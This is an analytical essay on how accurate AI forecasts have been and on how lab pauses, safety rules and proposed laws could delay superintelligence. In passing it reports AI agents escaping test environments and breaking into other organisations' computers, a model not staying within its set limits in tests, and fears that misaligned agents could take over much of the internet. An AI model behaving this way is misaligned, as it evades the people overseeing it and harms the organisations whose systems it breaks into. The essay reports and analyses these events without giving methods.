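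Experts underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, but only by about three problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert in late 2025 expected a best score of 14% on the benchmark's hardest problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast for 2026 was equivalent to solving about two. Luck has a large effect on scores in such a small set. A model that solves a third of such problems on average would get from three to seven right about five times in six. Todd's higher figure of 53% probably comes from a different set, because the benchmark's problems change over time.

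The errors in forecasts about mathematics are too large to blame on luck. In the December 2024 round of AI Impacts' survey, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. Computers verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, 28 years before that. A mathematician guided Claude, but the researchers probably didn't expect AI to do this so soon even with guidance. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

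Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also misjudged how scores rise. A score that doubles every six months goes from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32% in two years. Someone who saw only the first step and expected two more points every six months would predict 10%. The doubling has to stop as the score approaches 100%, but scores on many benchmarks start far below that.

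### What could bias the comparison

Todd started with an article he wrote in March 2025, which argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and then added LEAP questions he had answered. Critics had accused the article of repeating company hype, so he has a personal interest in finding that the hype was mostly justified. He does report his own errors in full, including the 7%. But a different choice of questions could have produced a different ranking. For example, he and most other forecasters were both right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

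Grading in October also makes forecasts for the end of 2026 look too cautious. A predicted best score of 32% is proved too low as soon as any model scores higher, but a prediction of 99% can't be proved too high until the year is over. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too optimistic, but in October it was too early to tell.

The same problem affects Ajeya Cotra's review of her January forecasts, *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), which she wrote five months before the year ended. Her forecast for the 50% time horizon already looked clearly too low by early March. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. At first she thought this prediction had failed too, but when she looked more closely, the answer was less clear, because news of a proof doesn't mean that a paper has been published.

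Forecasts for 2025 avoid this problem because the year is over. Epoch AI scored a survey in which just over 400 volunteers, many of them early in AI careers, predicted where several measures would stand at the end of that year.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
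| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The volunteers predicted benchmark scores well, though some of their forecasts were too high and others too low. They expected FrontierMath to reach 40% in 2025, while Todd, who was more optimistic than most of LEAP, later expected only 32% by the end of 2026. Most of the volunteers answered after OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score to 24%, which gave them some guidance.

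The forecasters were much less accurate on revenue, which was almost twice what they expected. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but that explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is still too low. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high that year, and OpenAI did raise it.

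Superforecasters sometimes do as well as experts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Todd's ranking may therefore hold only for AI, or only for a period when AI improved unusually fast. Superforecasters often start from how rarely big changes happen, which works well for wars and elections but badly for a quantity that doubles every few months.

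### Claims that failed

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor graded predictions about 2025 and found that most were too high, which is almost the opposite of what Todd concluded.

In 2024 Elon Musk said, "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." Taylor judged this mostly false, though she found it hard to grade because AI is very good at some things and poor at others. During 2025 Musk said digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year or, if not, "next year for sure". By early December 2026 nobody had shown such a system.

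Dario Amodei's best-known missed forecast is from March 2025, when he said, "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code." Taylor took September 2025 as the deadline and judged the prediction false in any sense that mattered. She did not think counting lines of code was a fair measure, so the verdict depends partly on what Amodei meant by "the code".

The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts both claims as misses, along with Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Of the five forecasts the site had settled by September 2026, the only correct one was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet with Paul Christiano that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's system scored exactly the 35 points needed for gold. Christiano, who had bet on slower progress, warned in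 November 2026 that superintelligence could be a year away. The site uses AI models to check its verdicts, and five cases are too few to show much about forecasters in general.

The site's oldest case is from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. The site marks this wrong because the number of radiologists in the US grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is a good reason to reject his career advice, but it doesn't settle whether he was wrong about AI, because hospitals may go on hiring radiologists even if a program reads scans better than they do.

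Taylor and Todd can both be right because they looked at different people. The typical forecaster was too cautious, while the people who attracted the most attention were often too bold. Survey respondents all answer the same question, including those who expect little to happen. Taylor collected predictions that people had chosen to make in public, and she notes that people who expect AI to be impressive soon are more likely to make them.

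A simple count of hits and misses can also make the more accurate forecaster look worse. One of Taylor's failed predictions gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. That prediction was about a year early, while the surveyed researchers' forecast of 2054 was 28 years late. The count records only the first as a miss, because 2054 hasn't come yet.

A count of right and wrong forecasts also doesn't mean much without the probabilities assigned to them. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts and found 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. Its writers were almost perfectly calibrated if they gave each forecast a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 80%.

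Readers could apply Todd's rule to promises that are still open. In September, OpenAI repeated its target date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, which was then 18 months away. If such targets take one to three times as long as stated, the system would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. But Todd's rule comes from claims about the next few months, and nobody knows whether it works for longer periods or for something as difficult as automating research.

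### What a good record says about superintelligence

Someone who has forecast benchmarks well will probably forecast the next one well too, but that is very little reason to believe their date for superintelligence. In the volunteers' survey, Epoch AI compared people who expected AI to outperform workers at every task by 2030 with people who expected this later. The first group predicted higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. If accurate forecasters are equally common in both groups, we can't use accuracy to judge which group is right. One year is a short test, though, and the faster progress of 2026 may have favoured those with early dates.

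A tally in a forum discussion, *How did Leo do*, rates three of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts as on track: the growth of AI's abilities, the pace of scaling and the amount companies would spend. It marks one as wrong, because he expected openly available models to fall far behind the best ones and they have stayed within three to six months. His forecast of AGI by 2027 is still open. The three successes make it more plausible, since AGI by 2027 would be very unlikely if scaling had stalled. But they don't show that AGI will arrive that soon, because someone who expects it in 2040 could have made the same three forecasts.

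A benchmark score can also reach the predicted level while the milestone it was meant to track is still far off. On RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, a score of 1 matches a reference solution by human experts. The volunteers predicted 1.1 for the end of 2025, and the best result was 1.13. Yet a year later, people still chose the direction of nearly all the research at the leading labs. RE-Bench problems are well defined and give quick feedback, unlike much real research.

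80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how many people in the industry expected training on mathematics and programming to improve AI's reasoning in messier fields too. During 2025 it became clear that this was happening less than they had hoped, although benchmark scores kept rising.

Even critics of early dates for superintelligence often praise the forecasters' record. Naam, who thinks their charts badly overstate what AI can do in real work, calls many of their predictions "stunningly accurate". Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that those who predicted rapid improvement were right, but finds it puzzling that growth and jobs have changed so little. Those effects could lag years behind AI's abilities, but his point is a fair reply to anyone who treats an accurate benchmark forecast as proof that the forecasters'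 other predictions will come true.

Forecasting skill may not carry over between kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash, and the systems did significantly worse. People may not have the same weakness, but few have been tested on anything like "when will superintelligence arrive if nobody slows down?"

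Frequent revision creates a further problem for anyone who keeps score. A common measure, the Brier score, is

score = (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose an event happens on 31 December. One forecaster gave it a 10% chance in January, 30% in June and 90% in December, while another said 50% all three times. On their last forecasts, the first scores 0.01 and the second 0.25, so the first looks far better. Averaged over all three, the first scores 0.44 and the second still 0.25.

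In December 2025 Eli Lifland's median for an automated coder was mid-2032, but less than a year later he thought a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, would likely arrive in 2027. If it does, his later forecast will have been accurate, and his December 2025 median will have been at least four years too late. Good forecasters change their minds when new evidence arrives, but a late correction is less useful to people who had to plan before it came.

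## How far could pauses, safety failures and rules move the date?

The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, so they will barely change the date of superintelligence. A coordinated slowdown could move it by years, but by early December nobody had agreed to one. The earliest forecasts don't account for one. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 only if nobody deliberately and substantially slows development, and Mowshowitz says on thezvi that his dates would move later if labs or governments acted together to limit progress. If 2027 ends without an SAR, the forecasters may have misjudged the technology, or somebody may have deliberately slowed its development.

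### What the labs have stopped so far

Most of the pauses followed incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments or broke into other organisations' computers.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in summer 2026 |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
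| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
| Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks in summer 2026 |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | No end date given by 30 November |

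None of these stopped a whole company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says tighter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the company kept running smaller experiments. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that work on customer products continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives the date the largest run restarted.

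OpenAI's September pause ended on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Another pause would not be surprising, because The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and had not verified the repairs.

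Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed public access more than it delayed OpenAI, which already had the model. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it in internal tests. Its successor was on sale about seven weeks later.

Anthropic's six-week delay is different because no incident prompted it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and fix over 18,000 security issues, and that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before a new frontier model may help improve future ones.

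Safeguards also use computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it. Even if a lab used all its chips for monitored work, it would still get 83% as much done as before. A lab whose computing power grows between 2.5-fold and fourfold a year would make up the difference in about two months.

### What people have proposed

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a longer delay than any lab has yet accepted. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make AI safer. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. His plan starts with independent evaluators inside each company, then adds coordination among companies in democratic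 countries, and finally coordination with governments such as China's. Labs would keep training models throughout.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law to enforce this. The law would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside the companies, and labs would have to meet safety standards before advancing further. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement by requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help to build better ones.

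A 90-day wait would at first delay progress by much less than 90 days per model, because the lab could keep using its previous model. Suppose a lab produces a new model every six months, and research goes 1.5 times as fast with each model as with the one before. In a three-month wait, the lab would do as much research with the older model as it could do in two months with the new one. It would lose one month, so the cycle would take seven months instead of six. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, the lab would lose about five days.

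The wait would matter far more if AI took over the research and each model built its successor. A 14-day wait would then allow at most 26 generations of models a year, and a 90-day wait only four. The rule would therefore do little to slow the present pace, but it would slow the fastest scenarios, in which superintelligence follows full automation within months.

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. OpenAI wants to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. It also wants labs to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold, with thresholds defined partly by perplexity. For the first threshold, labs would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman's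 prediction that monitoring and alignment will limit progress in the immediate term.

OpenAI's proposed limit on how far AI may exceed people could rule out superintelligence in the strict sense without delaying an SAR. Its proposed safeguards could delay every milestone, but OpenAI hasn't said how long it expects labs to need for them. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested a simpler rule, a cap on how much the best AI may improve each year. If governments capped growth in the capabilities index at 8 points a year, about its pace before 2024, progress that now takes four years would take just over seven.

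More than 1,300 employees of US frontier AI companies have signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter asks for the ability to slow down, and its signatories could disagree about when to use it. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, quote the letter in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* and take a similar position. They want the US to prepare now with measures that would do little harm if the danger proved to be exaggerated.

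The agreements governments have made would not slow anyone down by themselves. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press describes as a promise to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. Four days earlier, the US had announced a channel with China for reporting AI accidents and a regular dialogue on AI, according to Axios. The channel could make a later agreement easier, but it sets no limit on development.

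Some proposals would delay superintelligence well beyond 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's July proposal to delay it until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the plan depends on a joint regulatory regime with China. Semafor's *View* likens the plan to a fairy tale because it requires world leaders to suddenly set politics and greed aside. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

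### The case against braking

President Trump said in September that the US is "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. A binding US slowdown before 2029 would need his support or enough votes in Congress to override him. Mark Zuckerberg also implied that the industry doesn't need to slow down together. ETV Bharat reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay one of its own models over safety concerns.

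Others distrust the people who would enforce a slowdown. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that Amodei doesn't say how to keep the regulators under control. Le Pogam also expects the leading labs to write rules that keep competitors out. His first objection applies to any regulator. The second is weaker against a speed limit on frontier models, because the limit would slow the leading labs more than a small company that doesn't build such models.

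The most common argument against slowing down is that China would overtake the US. Even Amodei rejects a full pause partly for this reason. A reader discussing Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* points out that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on the capabilities index. An American model had first exceeded that score exactly six months earlier. Abu Baker concludes that the US could slow down for a month without losing its lead. That seems right, but a six-month lead can't cover a delay of one or two years.

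The lead may be larger than six months, since American labs have better models that they haven't released. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), also doubts that Chinese labs would push far beyond the present frontier if American ones stopped. Lifland (2026) is less willing to rely on this. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he argues that making the risk very small would take many years, so the US probably needs an agreement with China. If talks during a pause failed, he would resume AI research as slowly as the US could without losing to China.

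### How much would the date move?

Nobody has observed a long slowdown in frontier AI development, so these estimates rest on assumed numbers. They start with the invented forecaster from the first section, who gave superintelligence a 58% chance of arriving by 2030, with a median at the end of 2029. The table shows how that forecast changes if a slowdown begins early enough to delay every remaining possible arrival date by the same amount.

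| Delay | New median | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | End of 2029 | 58% |
| Six weeks | February 2030 | 57% |
| One year | End of 2030 | 50% |
| Two years | End of 2031 | 37% |

A delay of weeks is too small to matter compared with the uncertainty in any forecast. The delay of a year or two that Amodei wants could push a predicted arrival in 2029 or 2030 past the end of 2030, but a forecaster who was confident that superintelligence would arrive in 2027 would still expect it by 2030.

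Labs might have to pause for more than a year to delay superintelligence by a year. Suppose computing power normally quadruples and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If labs stop both training and the search for better algorithms but keep installing chips, the chips provide about 56% of the usual growth in effective compute. The labs can use all of these chips once training resumes, so a one-year halt would delay progress by only about five months. On these assumptions, a full year's delay would take a halt of more than two years. A given halt would cause a longer delay if investors refused to pay for chips that the labs couldn't use.

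A pause by one lab may change who reaches superintelligence first without moving the date much. Suppose Anthropic would get there in March 2029 and Google in June. Anthropic would still be first after a six-week pause, but a six-month pause would put Google first and delay superintelligence by only three months. Likewise, if China is six months behind the US and keeps its pace, a two-year halt by the US alone would delay superintelligence by six months. The delay could be longer if Chinese labs depend on copying American methods, because the halt would leave them less to copy.

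Safety failures make slowdowns harder to predict. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a group of misaligned agents might be able to take over much of the internet. An attack like that might quickly change Trump's mind, or the public's, about a slowdown. It is also most likely if AI is improving quickly, so forecasters shouldn't treat the speed of progress and the chance of a slowdown as independent.

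Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI improves fast enough for superintelligence by 2030, and a 30% chance of a long slowdown that would prevent it. If the two are independent, the overall chance of superintelligence by 2030 is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. But if the chance of a slowdown is 40% when progress is fast and 15% when it is slow, the overall chance falls to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, although the total chance of a slowdown is still 30%.

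### Was the forecast wrong, or did somebody slow down?

A forecaster who makes a date conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown" has an excuse if the date passes, and people will disagree about what counts as substantial. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as calling Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. By that standard, the condition has already failed. But a six-week delay could only explain why an SAR arrived in early 2028 instead of late 2027, not why it arrived in 2030.

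Measurements from before a slowdown are the best evidence of whether the forecast was on course. For example, governments might impose a one-year slowdown in July 2027, and the year might end without an SAR. If AI still chose experiments less well than a median researcher in June, the forecast of an SAR in 2027 was probably already failing. If AI had passed the best researchers at some kinds of experiment and was still speeding up, the slowdown is a more convincing explanation for the miss.

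Labs that kept going offer a second check on whether a pause explains a delay. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while its competitors were holding models back. If Google has similar chips and methods and also fails to build an SAR by the end of 2027, a pause at Anthropic can't explain why nobody has one.

The stated reason for a pause needs checking too, because a company whose next model was disappointing could describe the delay as caution. Evaluators with access to unreleased models could tell whether progress had stalled before the company paused. A pause can also be a sign of fast progress. When OpenAI slowed down in August, one reason it gave was the rapid advance of its internal research.
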